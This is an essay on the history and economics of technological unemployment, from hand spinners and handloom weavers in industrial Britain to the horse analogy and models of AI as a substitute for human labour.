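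Nobody is sure what changed Ricardo's mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think it was the distress of the handloom weavers. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, and in August 1819 soldiers broke up a reform meeting of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, many of them angry about weavers' pay. But his chapter never mentions power looms, and Acemoglu and Johnson admit that no one has found a decisive moment. *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) describes other explanations. Hollander credits Ricardo's reading of Malthus, while Ricardo's biographers credit John Barton, who argued in 1817 that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected this at the time, but by April 1821 he privately acknowledged that Barton had made him reconsider. This is better evidence for Barton's influence than Ricardo's committee work is for the weavers', though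 the protests may have sent him back to Barton.

### The loss of control

Ricardo wrote about wages and jobs but said little about what the work was like. The historian E. P. Thompson made the experience of work a main theme of *The Making of the English Working Class*, published in the 1960s. Thompson described the handloom weaver working among his family. Young children wound bobbins, older ones helped with the shuttle, and his wife wove between other chores. They could talk or sing as they worked and stop for meals when they chose. In the good years before 1800, some weavers reportedly worked only four days a week.

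In a mill, the owner decided all this. Thompson wrote that a man who went into one fell in status to "a servant or a 'hand'". Mill workers also found it harder to leave. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that mill owners in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had quit one another's mills. Workers had no legal right to bargain together, and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Thompson's argument is about pay as well as dignity, because workers with so little power could not demand a share of the gains from the machines.

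The weavers' behaviour supports his view less than it seems to. By 1820 a factory hand earned about a quarter more than a handloom weaver, yet hundreds of thousands of weavers stayed at their looms, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm concluded that many preferred near-starvation to the mill. But most weavers could not have moved even if they had wanted to. Cotton factories added only about 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, when there were some 240,000 handloom weavers, and they mostly hired women and children. We therefore can't infer from the pay gap how much the weavers valued their independence.

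Home workers did not always control their terms either. Thomas Griggs could set the rate for the Essex widow who spun for him, though she could choose her hours. Still, even historians who are hopeful about machines accept much of Thompson's point. Mokyr and colleagues wrote that the trouble with factories was the "low quality of work in the mills", not a shortage of it. In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) write that workers usually gained higher and steadier wages in return for longer hours, more danger, more exhausting work and, above all, the employer's control. They also cite the economist Alessandro Nuvolari's view that machine breakers mainly wanted to steer industry away from machines that required factory discipline. This fits the behaviour of the Blackburn crowd of 1779, which left the small jennies alone.

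### Why higher output may not raise wages

Acemoglu and Johnson combine Ricardo's later view with Thompson's. They call the belief that higher productivity always raises wages the "productivity bandwagon". They argue that the link between productivity and wages depends on conditions that may be missing, mainly because a machine can raise average productivity while lowering marginal productivity, on which pay depends.

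Suppose ten people in a village each weave 10 shillings' worth of cloth a week by hand. If one left, the village would make 10 shillings' worth less, so average and marginal productivity are both 10 shillings, and a weaver can earn about that much. Then an owner opens a shed of power looms. Four people can mind the looms, which make 170 shillings' worth of cloth a week. The other six carry and clean, and each adds 5 shillings' worth.

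Output has doubled to 200 shillings. But if one person left, the owner would keep the looms running and do without a carrier, so marginal productivity has fallen to 5 shillings. Anyone can learn to mind a loom, so the minders can't demand much more than that either.

| | Output | Average productivity | Marginal productivity and wage | All wages | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlooms | 100s | 10s | 10s | 100s | 0 |
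| Power looms | 200s | 20s | 5s | 50s | 150s |
| Power looms and new work | 242s | 24.2s | 12s | 120s | 122s |

In the last row, cloth has become cheap enough to be worth printing with patterns, and each printer adds 12 shillings. If there is printing work for anyone who wants it, the six carriers become printers, and the owner has to pay the minders 12 shillings too or they will leave to print. Another industry hiring at 12 shillings would have the same effect. Acemoglu and Johnson think this is roughly what happened when machines took over spinning, because cheap yarn made weavers scarce. But when the power loom arrived, machines already did much of the spinning, and clothing was too small a part of most families' budgets for cheaper cloth to create many jobs elsewhere.

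Bargaining power also matters. If the owners agree not to hire one another's workers, a printer who adds 12 shillings cannot move to another owner for higher pay, and his own may go on paying 5. Workers who organise might win some of the owner's 150 shillings even without any new work. But if they only forced the wage up to 12 shillings, the owner would dismiss the carriers, who add 5 each, so the workers would have to bargain over jobs as well as pay.

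Economists often use models in which none of this can happen. In the best known, the Cobb–Douglas production function, marginal productivity is a fixed fraction of average productivity. If the fraction is two-thirds, a machine that raises average productivity from 10 shillings to 20 must also raise marginal productivity, from about 6.7 shillings to 13.3.

An optimist could also object that the village has only one shed, and that 150 shillings a week would attract rivals. A second shed would hire four of the six carriers, leaving two, so the wage would stay at 5 shillings. With a third shed, the owners would need twelve minders in a village of ten people and would have to outbid one another. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that wages rise with productivity if owners can keep adding machines without raising the cost of capital, at least when doubling both machines and workers doubles output. How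 long wages stay low then depends on how fast owners can save and build, and on whether people will buy all the cloth.

The handloom weavers fit the model less well than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a 2026 summary of their research, attributes the collapse of weavers' wages to the spread of power looms throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820. But in the figures Acemoglu and Johnson use, there were only 2,400 power looms in 1813, compared with about 212,000 handloom weavers, and weavers' piece rates had been falling since about 1800. The number of weavers had nearly doubled since 1788, so at first they were probably competing mainly with one another. The power loom better explains why their pay never recovered than why it first fell.

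Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that people chose these machines and working conditions and could have chosen others. They think wages rose faster after about 1850 because railways and heavy industry created new tasks, and because more workers gained the vote and joined unions. They see the same choice with AI, which firms can use to replace and monitor workers or to give them new tasks.

### The history that gets left out

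Schneider and Vipond criticise books about the future of work for treating history superficially. Many summarise it in a short chapter after the introduction: nearly everyone was poor for thousands of years, the British invented some machines, a few workers lost their jobs, and by the middle of the nineteenth century most people were better off. The books rarely cover what happened to the workers who lost their jobs, or to their families and towns.

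Professional historians have sometimes been careless about the loss of hand spinning too. In 1926 J. H. Clapham wrote that other rural work had replaced it, and that the loss was severe only for some "widows and others who had lived by spinning". Schneider and Vipond say he gave no evidence. Later historians who debated living standards mostly counted men.

The best example for this view is the British boot trade. Machines eliminated about 150,000 jobs there and created about 142,000, so the total barely changed. But Vipond found that the people who had made boots by the old methods didn't move into the new jobs. When American telephone companies automated their switchboards in the early twentieth century, many of the operators likewise left paid work or took worse-paid jobs.

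In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who with Michael Osborne had estimated that up to 47% of American jobs could be automated, argues that for most of history rulers blocked machines that threatened people's work, partly for fear of unrest. According to a well-known story, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his stocking frame in 1589 because it would turn her subjects into beggars, though she may have been giving in to the hosiers' guilds. A society that blocks such machines avoids the harm but stays poor, which is the trap of the title. Britain escaped it partly because its government sided with the factory owners against the machine breakers. Frey thinks the workers who resisted were right about their own interests, even though their descendants gained. He warns that people who expect to lose from new machines today may vote to block them.

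Schneider and Vipond's case has gaps. They write that earlier industrial revolutions did lasting damage to workers and their families, but also that hardly anyone has studied the effects on later generations, and that researchers have measured job losses in only a handful of trades. The cautionary writers can also be careless with history. Acemoglu and Johnson rely on a 1919 book to claim that weaving soon absorbed the displaced spinners, and Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers* says that many of them became weavers. Schneider's research on hand spinning contradicts these accounts, finding that the job losses lasted into the 1830s.

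### What counts as technological unemployment

Some of the dispute is about what "technological unemployment" means. The American economist Sumner Slichter used the term in the *New Republic* in February 1928, two years before the essay by Keynes, who usually gets the credit for it. Küsters and Schneider searched twelve leading economics journals for the term and found 133 relevant articles, 85 of which never defined it. In 97 of the 133, economists said or implied that technological unemployment was possible, and in only four did they say it was not. Since most of the articles left the term undefined, the economists who agreed it was possible may have meant different things by it.

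A net loss of 8,000 jobs in the boot trade would barely show in the national unemployment rate, but it might mean a great deal of unemployment among bootmakers. Küsters and Schneider therefore want economists to say whether they mean unemployment in the whole economy, in an occupation or for an individual, and whether the effect is permanent. Only three of the 133 articles treated it purely as a permanent condition.

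They would count only people who are looking for work, as official statistics do, to separate the unemployed from people who have become rich enough not to need a job. This definition is a problem for household spinning, the case Schneider knows best. A village woman who stopped looking for spinning because the clothier no longer sent any would not count as unemployed, although she had lost her income to a machine. She would count if the definition were based on work that was lost and not replaced within a reasonable time.

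Most people on both sides can agree that machines put some workers out of a job for a while, and few claim that machines have ever permanently reduced the demand for labour. They disagree mainly about whether whole occupations went without comparable work for ten, twenty or forty years.

### How many working lives

Optimists reply that the gains did arrive, but slowly, because there was little to share at first. ITIF (2020), an American think tank that favours new technology, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that British wages rose by 12% between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose by 16%. If wages had kept pace with output, workers in 1820 would have earned less than 4% more than they did. Output per worker grew by under 0.4% a year until 1830. *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution* (1997) suggests that growth was slow because even in 1830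 the modern industries employed perhaps one worker in ten, and most of the others worked much as people had a century before.

If Crafts is right, employers as a whole kept little that could have gone to workers. This weakens the argument that wages lagged because workers had no power, at least at the national level. Other historians' wage estimates differ, mostly because they measure prices differently.

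Most historians agree that real wages rose steadily only from the mid or late 1830s, and some put the improvement as late as the mid-1840s. The period from 1770 to 1840 spans two working lives of 35 years each. A girl who began spinning at ten in 1780 would have been 75 in 1845.

Average wages also leave out the people who lost the most. A wage index covers only people who have work, so a spinner whose pay fell from a few pence a day to nothing dropped out of the average instead of lowering it.

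## The view that people are now in the position of the horse

In one of Ricardo's examples, a farmer stops feeding fifty of his men and gives the food to horses. A century later farmers began to get rid of their horses, and some writers think today's workers have more in common with the horses than with the farm hands, who could look for other work.

### Leontief's warning

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for research on how industries depend on one another, repeatedly compared people to horses. Journalists often quote him as saying that "humans could go the way of horses", but Edwards points out that this shortens what he wrote. The full version is in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. Leontief wrote that "the role of humans as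 the most important factor of production" was "bound to diminish", as the role of horses in farming was "first diminished and then eliminated" when tractors came in.

He thought earlier machines had helped workers because they replaced muscle. Someone still had to control the engine, so the mental part of a job became more valuable and wages rose. But computers were taking over the mental part too. In a 1982 passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he described them doing simple office tasks first and then increasingly complex ones.

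Leontief also answered the argument that workers could always keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. He wrote that cutting a horse's oats might have delayed the purchase of a tractor, but only for a while, because tractors could keep improving and a horse's ration could only be cut so far.

Leontief (1979) warned in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that statistics could hide the problem. If a steady harvest is divided by a falling number of horses, each horse appears to become more productive every year. With a steady harvest, the American figures for 1930 to 1960 would have made the average horse look six times as productive, while farmers were deciding that they could do without horses.

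Leontief's timing was poor. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but then fell, and it has stayed below that level for most of the time since. He was milder when he studied the question in detail. He and Duchin concluded in their 1986 book, with a proviso about the economy, that computers would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

### Why the horse stopped paying for its keep

Demand for horses grew during the first century of machines. A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times the weight that it could pull in a cart. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade, cutting the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States the horse population grew from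 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026).

The 3 million horses and mules on American farms in 1960 exclude animals kept elsewhere, but the total had fallen by roughly 85% by then. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, so the horses disappeared partly through age and death, like the older workers in Clague's remark.

A horse in 1950 could plough as much land as a horse in 1910, but the ploughing was worth less. Suppose a horse costs $1.20 a day to keep and ploughs one acre a day, for which neighbours will pay $2. Then tractors bring the price of ploughing an acre down to 80 cents. Feed gets cheaper too, because fewer horses eat it. The price of hay did halve between 1910 and 1930. But the stable, the horseshoes and the farmer's time cost as much as before.

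| Per day | Before tractors | After tractors |
|---|---|---|
| Price of ploughing an acre | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| Horse's feed | $0.60 | $0.30 |
| Stable, shoes and farmer's time | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Left over for the farmer | $0.80 | −$0.10 |

The farmer now loses 10 cents a day on a horse that works as hard as ever. A smaller ration could eliminate that loss, but if better tractors bring the price of the horse's work down to 50 cents, the horse won't pay for itself even if its feed is free.

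Let *q* be the marginal productivity of a day's work, *p* the price of each unit produced, and *s* the cost of a day's living. The work covers the worker's living costs as long as *p* × *q* is at least *s*. For the horse, *q* stayed at one acre, *p* fell from $2 to 80 cents, and *s* fell only from $1.20 to 90 cents.

### Close and distant substitutes

Whether the same could happen to people depends largely on how closely machines can stand in for them. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, discusses a simple model by Matthew Barnett in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour. Call buildings and equipment *K*, people *H* and machine workers *M*. If a third of income goes to the owners of *K*, a common assumption, output is

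*K*^(1/3) × (*H* + *M*)^(2/3)

Because the model adds *M* to *H*, one more machine worker has the same effect as one more person. The wage is proportional to the cube root of *K* / (*H* + *M*), so adding seven machine workers for every person, with no new buildings or equipment, halves the wage.

Now suppose that machines and people are good at different things. One way to write this is to replace (*H* + *M*) with (√*H* + √*M*)². The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one kind of worker for the other when their relative pay changes, is then 2 instead of infinite. Tabarrok reports an elasticity of just under 2 between workers with more and less education.

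| Machine workers per person | Wage if they are perfect substitutes | Wage if the elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 50 | 154 |
| 63 | 25 | 208 |

If staying alive costs half of today's wage, people in the middle column can afford to live as long as there are no more than seven machine workers per person. In the right-hand column, people get richer as the number of machine workers grows.

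With eight times as much *K* (buildings and equipment), the wage in the middle column's second row would return to 100, and Tabarrok expects investment of this kind to support wages. But owners will also keep adding machine workers as long as each one earns more than it costs to build and run. A person who does the same work earns the same amount, so the wage falls towards the cost of the machine. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages stay above subsistence only while it costs more to have a machine do a person's work for a day than it costs a person to live for a day.

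Between these extremes, some tasks still need a person and others don't. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models what happens as the number of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero. Even then, total labour income can hold up if people become productive enough at the remaining tasks and if investment and the rest of the economy grow fast enough to make up the difference.

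### AI as a general substitute

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI will be much closer to the middle column than earlier machines were. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he discusses AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and can use a computer in every way a person can. He accepts the usual history of farming and, in a passage Lockwood copied out, agrees there is no fixed "lump of labor" for machines to use up. But he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same pattern.

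Speed is one of Amodei's reasons, but the horse comparison depends more on the range of work AI can do. Tractors could not do factory work, so displaced farm workers could move into it. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarises Amodei's argument that AI affects neighbouring jobs at the same time and is well suited to the new jobs that would normally appear, which is what he means by calling it a general substitute for labour. He expects it to improve from the level of weaker workers to that of stronger ones, so people of lower ability might lose out in every occupation at once and become a badly paid or unemployed underclass. He does not think AI's remaining weaknesses will protect anyone for long, because developers have usually fixed such weaknesses within months.

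In July 2026, Peter McCrory, the head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, did not yet see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). This is weak evidence about whether Amodei is right about later systems, because the number of horses in America was also near its peak when the first light tractors went on sale.

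The economist Luis Garicano argues in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) that people will end up in the position of the horse only if AI can work without a person, there is more computing power than there are problems to use it on, and new problems are expensive to define.

Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of those it tries, so each attempt is worth $80. Someone also has to define each task by specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. If this costs $30, firms will keep creating tasks until they run short of computing power, which will then rent for the remaining $50 per attempt. Firms will pay people whose work saves computing power. If defining a task costs $90 instead, nobody will create new ones. Computers will stand idle, the price of using them will fall to zero, and people who can solve fewer than 80% of the problems will lose their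 jobs. Those who can solve more will still handle the AI's failures, but there will be fewer failures as AI improves.

If every task needs a person, for legal reasons or because someone has to be responsible, human time becomes scarce. All the income then goes to workers, and their wages become more equal. Garicano gives the example of radiologists, who are in greater demand than ever although AI beat them on some tests as early as 2017.

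His model shows when wages stay above zero, but it leaves out the cost of living, so a positive wage may still be too low to live on, as a horse's 80 cents a day could be. It also treats the amount of computing power as fixed. If firms can build more computers, a rent of $50 will encourage them to do so until the rent falls to roughly the cost of building another. Defining tasks cheaply keeps people in work for longer, but it may not keep their wages above subsistence.

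### People can drive tractors

Tabarrok mainly replies that people, unlike horses, can use new machines. Food prices have fallen sharply, but farmers still earn a living because each grows so much more. In the symbols above, their *q* rose when *p* fell, while the horse's *q* stayed at one acre. He also argues that engines were about a hundred times better than horses at everything, which made them nearly perfect substitutes for horses. AI is much better than people at some tasks and only a little better, or worse, at others.

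The comparison with the horse fits the tractor of 1960 better than the tractor of 1920. Early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing plants. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could. Rubber tyres later made tractors useful for hauling. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor maker assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs, and that forecast would have looked sensible for the next twenty-five years. The gaps in what AI can do today are a reason to expect people to have work for now, but they are a poor guide to how long that work will last.

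Horses gained from technology too, as the canals show, but they couldn't learn a different job once engines had taken all of theirs. People can, and Tabarrok expects them to move up to supervising AI systems, as researchers or as the heads of firms staffed by AI. RethinkX's *What do you mean by “this time we are the horses”?* replies that adaptability only helps if there is other work that machines can't also do.

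Someone also has to pay for workers' tools. An investor can buy better equipment for workers or machines that need no workers, and will choose whichever earns more. If capital again receives a third of the income from work that people do, wages avoid falling only if the productivity of that work grows at least a third as fast as that of fully automated production. If automated production improves by 9% a year, people with their tools need to improve by 3%. If the rates are instead 10% and 2%, wages fall by about 2% a year and halve in 35 years, even though workers become more productive throughout.

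### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Many people share Mokyr and colleagues' argument from comparative advantage, in which a robot bakes while a person cuts hair. In *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but still thinks the vast majority of people could have well-paid jobs. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Philip Trammell explains the usual reasoning by remarking that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world.

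Horses had a comparative advantage as well. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul four loads, and a tractor can plough six acres or haul sixty loads. The tractor is better at both, but by a much wider margin at hauling, so the horse should plough. Each acre the horse ploughs saves the tractor a sixth of a day, in which it can haul ten more loads. If a load pays 8 cents, the horse's work is worth 80 cents a day. Keeping the horse costs 90 cents a day, so the farmer sells it.

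Comparative advantage determines which job the horse does best, but whether that job pays for the horse's keep depends on prices. Trammell accepts that people's wages could also fall to zero.

Amodei adds another problem in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. If AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, even the small effort of dealing with the person could exceed the gain from their work. Somebody has to explain the task, wait for the answer and check it. If a person's whole day of work saves an AI system thirty seconds, those steps have to take less than thirty seconds to be worthwhile.

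More hopefully, AI may make living cheaper, so a low wage would buy more. Horses also became cheaper to keep, but not by enough to keep them in work, because tractors didn't reduce the cost of stabling. Housing might be the equivalent for people, since machines can put up buildings more cheaply but can't make more land where people want to live.

### What zero demand for labour would take

Albrecht agrees that if AI were a perfect substitute for people, any cost advantage would put everyone out of work. He doubts the premise, and points out that if demand for human labour were zero, no spending would pay a person anywhere in the supply chain. Buying a cup of coffee pays a barista, a roaster, a lorry driver, a farmer and the people who made the lorry. AI would have to replace all of them, along with the people who do similar work for every other product.

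He then looks at how people spend the money that automation saves, as in the argument about cheap food. So far, they have spent it on things that other people do. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on goods, but they now spend about two-thirds of it on services, where workers receive a larger share of the income. One study he cites attributes over 75% of such shifts to people getting richer rather than to changes in relative prices. The industries that buy the most software pay 67% of their income to workers, compared with 55% in those that buy the least.

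There are reasons to think some of this would continue. In one experiment that Albrecht describes, people valued human-made art 44% more if others couldn't have the same piece, but AI-made art only 21% more. *What will remain for people to do* also points to work that people think a human should do for moral reasons, even if a machine could do it better.

Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy and that at least 30% of the spending on the other 15% pays for human labour. Workers would then receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all income. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on two numbers he picked. Trammell counters that AI will keep inventing new products that compete with human ones, as new soft drinks reduced original Coca-Cola from half of the market to under 20%. He also thinks investment could take a growing share of spending. *Don't write off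 human labor yet* makes the related point that human work is safe only if human preferences, not those of machines, determine what the economy produces.

A fall to 4.5% would also be drastic. Zhao (2026), writing for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports that McCrory's extreme scenario lowers labour's share by about 15 points from a starting level of 60%. With a fall from 60% to 4.5%, average pay would stay the same only if total income grew more than thirteenfold. Amodei has suggested that growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible. A thirteenfold rise would take about 27 years at 10% and 14 years at 20%. If labour's share fell to 4.5% sooner than that, average pay would fall.

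Avoiding a fall to zero is the wrong test, because even horses met it. Some farms still kept them in 1960, and people still pay to watch them race. The comparison is frightening because most horses disappeared, and Albrecht's calculation doesn't rule out a similar fall in most people's wages.

### Owners and voters

The clearest difference between people and horses is what happens when their work loses its value. A farmer could decide not to feed a horse, but nobody owns a person, and people can live on savings, family or the state. Tabarrok adds that people own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. But those profits go to shareholders, and someone who has always lived on a wage may own no shares.

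Leontief made the same distinction in 1979, when he wrote that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. In 1983 he joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. For people, he proposed sharing the remaining work through shorter weeks, longer holidays and earlier retirement. He opposed raising hourly pay to make up for shorter hours, because this would make employers automate faster. He wanted the government to top up incomes instead, as it already did through Social Security and unemployment insurance.

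Amodei also thinks a problem this large would need government action, and suggests that rich companies might go on paying employees who no longer add any economic value. But he worries that democracy may stop working if the economy no longer needs most of the population, because he thinks it ultimately rests on that need. Mowshowitz thinks people will lose the leverage they have from being needed, however the wealth is shared out.

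Retired people are some evidence against this view. Most of them produce little that employers would pay for, yet governments send them pensions and politicians compete for their votes. But they worked for decades first, and most pensions depend on taxes or profits that other people still work to produce.

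## What happened to hand spinners and handloom weavers

Historians disagree about whether women usually found other work when clothiers stopped sending them wool to spin. Hand spinning was probably the largest employment in Britain outside farming, so The Economist's claim that new technology has never put large numbers of people out of work for a long time depends heavily on what happened to these women.

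### The disappearance of spinning

Nobody in Britain counted the unemployed in 1800, so Schneider's 2026 article in the journal *Past & Present* draws on more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could get and where. His 2023 working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, used more than 2,200 observations from such sources. The most important evidence comes from three surveys.

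Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England three times and published his observations and reports from correspondents. Women could get work nearly everywhere, and his books mention spinning in more than half of the places for which they give any information. Frederick Eden's three volumes on the condition of the poor, published in 1797, cover fewer places, and Schneider found only a handful with little or seasonal work. In 1832 the Poor Law Commissioners, who were preparing to reform poor relief, sent parishes a list of questions, including some about employment. They published the replies in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 14% had no work for women and 34% had little or irregular work. Work was seasonal in 19%, including some of the 34%. Some parishes mentioned the loss of spinning although the Commissioners hadn't asked about it.

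Schneider also compared places that appear in both Young's books and the parish replies. Around 1770 women had work in all of these places, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. Women spun in more than 40% of them. By the early 1830s none of the replies from these places mentioned spinning, women in half of the places had little or irregular work, and in more than 20% the work was seasonal. Women had done much of their spinning when the farms didn't need them, so losing it left many idle for part of the year. A woman who worked in the fields for four months and spun for eight would have lost two-thirds of her working year but still had a job every summer.

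The new factories had far too few jobs to replace the work lost in hand spinning. Schneider calculates that they employed under 1% of the population in 1851, and that more than half of those workers were men and boys. Spinning had employed 8% in 1770, so about 7.5% of the population would have needed other work. These percentages slightly exaggerate the gap because the population more than doubled between those years. There were about 700,000 spinners in 1770, and at most about 100,000 women and girls had the new factory jobs in 1851.

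This is good evidence that spinning vanished and that many country women couldn't get steady work in the early 1830s, but weaker evidence that the loss of spinning caused the whole shortage. Humphries and Schneider note that arable farms were hiring less labour at about the same time. England's population had also roughly doubled since Young's tours, so more women were competing for the available work. Young mentioned spinning in somewhat more than 40% of the matched places, while half had little or irregular work by the early 1830s. Unless he overlooked a good deal of spinning, some places that never had much of it were probably short of work too.

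The replies can't be used to count unemployed women either. Only about one parish in ten answered, and a local official or clergyman described each parish in general terms. A reply of "little work" could describe a parish with fifty women or a thousand. The replies also don't follow individuals over time. A girl who began spinning at ten in 1770 would have been 72 in 1832, so the women in the replies were mostly her daughters' and granddaughters' age. Many of them had probably spun when they were young, because machines took over wool and flax spinning later than cotton spinning.

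Historians have much better evidence for a later trade, English bootmaking. Vipond's study of it uses more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911. According to its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), machines rarely pushed out men who were already bootmakers, and the craft shrank because young men stopped joining it. The loss of about 150,000 craft jobs was therefore less harsh than the number suggests. Spinners probably had less protection. An old bootmaker could presumably keep some of his customers, but most spinners depended on a merchant to send them fibre, and he had no reason to do so once mill yarn was cheaper.

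### Why spinners could not follow the work

Factory pay in the 1790s was probably about twice what hand spinners had usually earned during the century, but Humphries and Schneider explain why so few spinners could take factory jobs. The first mills needed water power, and many stood in isolated valleys in the Peak District and Lancashire. They needed many women and children but had few jobs for men, so a farm labourer's family could move there only by giving up his wages. Mill owners had so much trouble recruiting families that many took orphans from the parishes as apprentices. Steam later let them build in towns, but those towns were far from the old spinning districts of East Anglia and the West Country, and men got many of the better jobs, which were on the spinning mules.

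The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought spinners did not need mill work because, as they wrote in 1919, weaving had "offered employment to any surplus labor from spinning". Acemoglu and Johnson agree. The Hammonds were trying to explain why workers stopped attacking spinning machines after 1779. But spinners in an Essex village had no mill nearby to attack, so the lack of riots is weak evidence that they had found work.

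Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that Britain had about 37,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1780, 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. Even if all 203,000 additional weavers had been former spinners, they would have made up fewer than three in ten of the spinners of 1770. The additional weavers and the 115,000 people who worked in cotton-spinning mills in 1820 together equal less than half the number of spinners in 1770, and many of the mill workers were men.

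Some of the new weavers also came from other jobs. William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, an early history of the period, quotes a Dr Gaskell, who wrote that "great numbers of agricultural labourers deserted their occupations" for the loom. Farmers had to raise wages to keep their men.

The Hammonds' account fits Lancashire better than the country as a whole. A weaver's wife there might have lost a shilling or two a week from spinning, while her husband gained several because he no longer had to wait for yarn. In Suffolk a labourer's wife lost the same amount and her husband gained nothing. Schneider (2023) likewise concludes that the effect on family incomes depended on who was in the household and what work was available nearby. Eden may have found so few places short of work in 1797 because cotton spinning mechanised first and the weaving boom was strongest in the cotton districts.

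Humphries and Schneider (2021) argue in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work* that the government accepted the spinners' unemployment partly because male weavers were earning more. They think the loss of spinning pushed many women out of paid work for good.

According to *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026), an Economist newsletter reported that historians now blame much of the period's hardship on high food prices, which wars and trade policy had pushed up. Expensive bread made most working families poorer and the loss of a woman's earnings harder to bear, but it can't explain why a parish had no work for women. Many people at the time connected the disappearance of spinning with the rapid rise in spending on poor relief.

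### What the spinners earned

Schneider's figure of 700,000 spinners is on the cautious side. Muldrew (2011), in *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’*, estimated the size of the spinning workforce from the late sixteenth century until just before mechanisation, and historians have quoted different totals from his work. Many Headed Monster's *Alice Clark 100 Reading Group* (2019), a post on a history blog, gives his estimate for the later eighteenth century as nearly 75% of all women over 14, or about 1.5 million people. Humphries and Schneider cite him for more than a million women and children by 1750, while Schneider's recent summary gives perhaps 10% of England's population in 1770, or only about 650,000.

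Much of the range probably comes from historians' different assumptions about how many hours a spinner worked. Suppose a county's clothiers need a million pounds of yarn a year, and a woman who spins full time makes 2 pounds a week, or 100 pounds in a fifty-week year. That is enough work for 10,000 women, or for 25,000 if each spins only two days in five. Humphries and Schneider divided the country's supply of fibre by their own estimates of output per spinner, and think it would have needed more than 500,000 spinners in 1750 if all of them worked full time. When machines take over the spinning, the same total pay disappears whichever count is right, but a higher count spreads the loss over more families.

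Historians have argued more fiercely about how well spinning paid, because Allen uses it to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. He holds that British labour was expensive compared with capital and fuel, which made machines that replaced workers worth inventing. He argues that as the wool trade grew in the seventeenth century, clothiers ran short of spinners and had to pay them more. In his account, these higher wages made the spinning jenny and the water frame profitable for the first time, so Hargreaves and Arkwright spent the money to develop them.

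In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider traced Allen's figures for spinners' pay to five estimates by Muldrew. Several of these came from pamphlets by people who wanted to promote one branch of the cloth trade over another. Muldrew also took a rate of 3 pence a pound from a 1588 document, but Humphries and Schneider found that the document gave 1.4 pence for one kind of cloth and 2 pence for another. Their own series, built from account books, spinning schools, poor-law records and other sources, showed that pay was low and rose little before the machines appeared.

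Allen replied in *Spinning their wheels* (2018) that Humphries and Schneider had thousands of observations of women's earnings but did not know how many hours the women had worked, so low weekly earnings could reflect short hours at a good hourly wage. He also objected that their evidence on output came mainly from schools and charities, which chose people because they were unproductive.

In *Wages at the Wheel*, Humphries and Schneider (2019) added more than 1,500 observations and replied that spinners' hours hardly affect whether a machine is worth inventing. Clothiers paid by the pound, so a pound of yarn cost the same whether it took the spinner one day or two. Humphries and Schneider also rejected Allen's assumption that spinners worked about 100 days a year because they preferred leisure. Many poor women spun for as long as they had fibre and stopped when the merchant had none to send.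 They argued that charity spinners were a real and probably growing part of the workforce.

They also explained how demand for spinners could grow without raising their pay. A village spinner often had few merchants to sell her labour to, and those merchants could act together. Suffolk clothiers met once a year at the wool hall to decide what they would pay. In the business papers of one Suffolk family, the Oakes, rates fell when trade was slack and rarely rose again when it recovered. Allen cited the blanket trade around Witney in Oxfordshire as a competitive market, but from 1711 its manufacturers had a chartered company that organised them against wage increases for their weavers.

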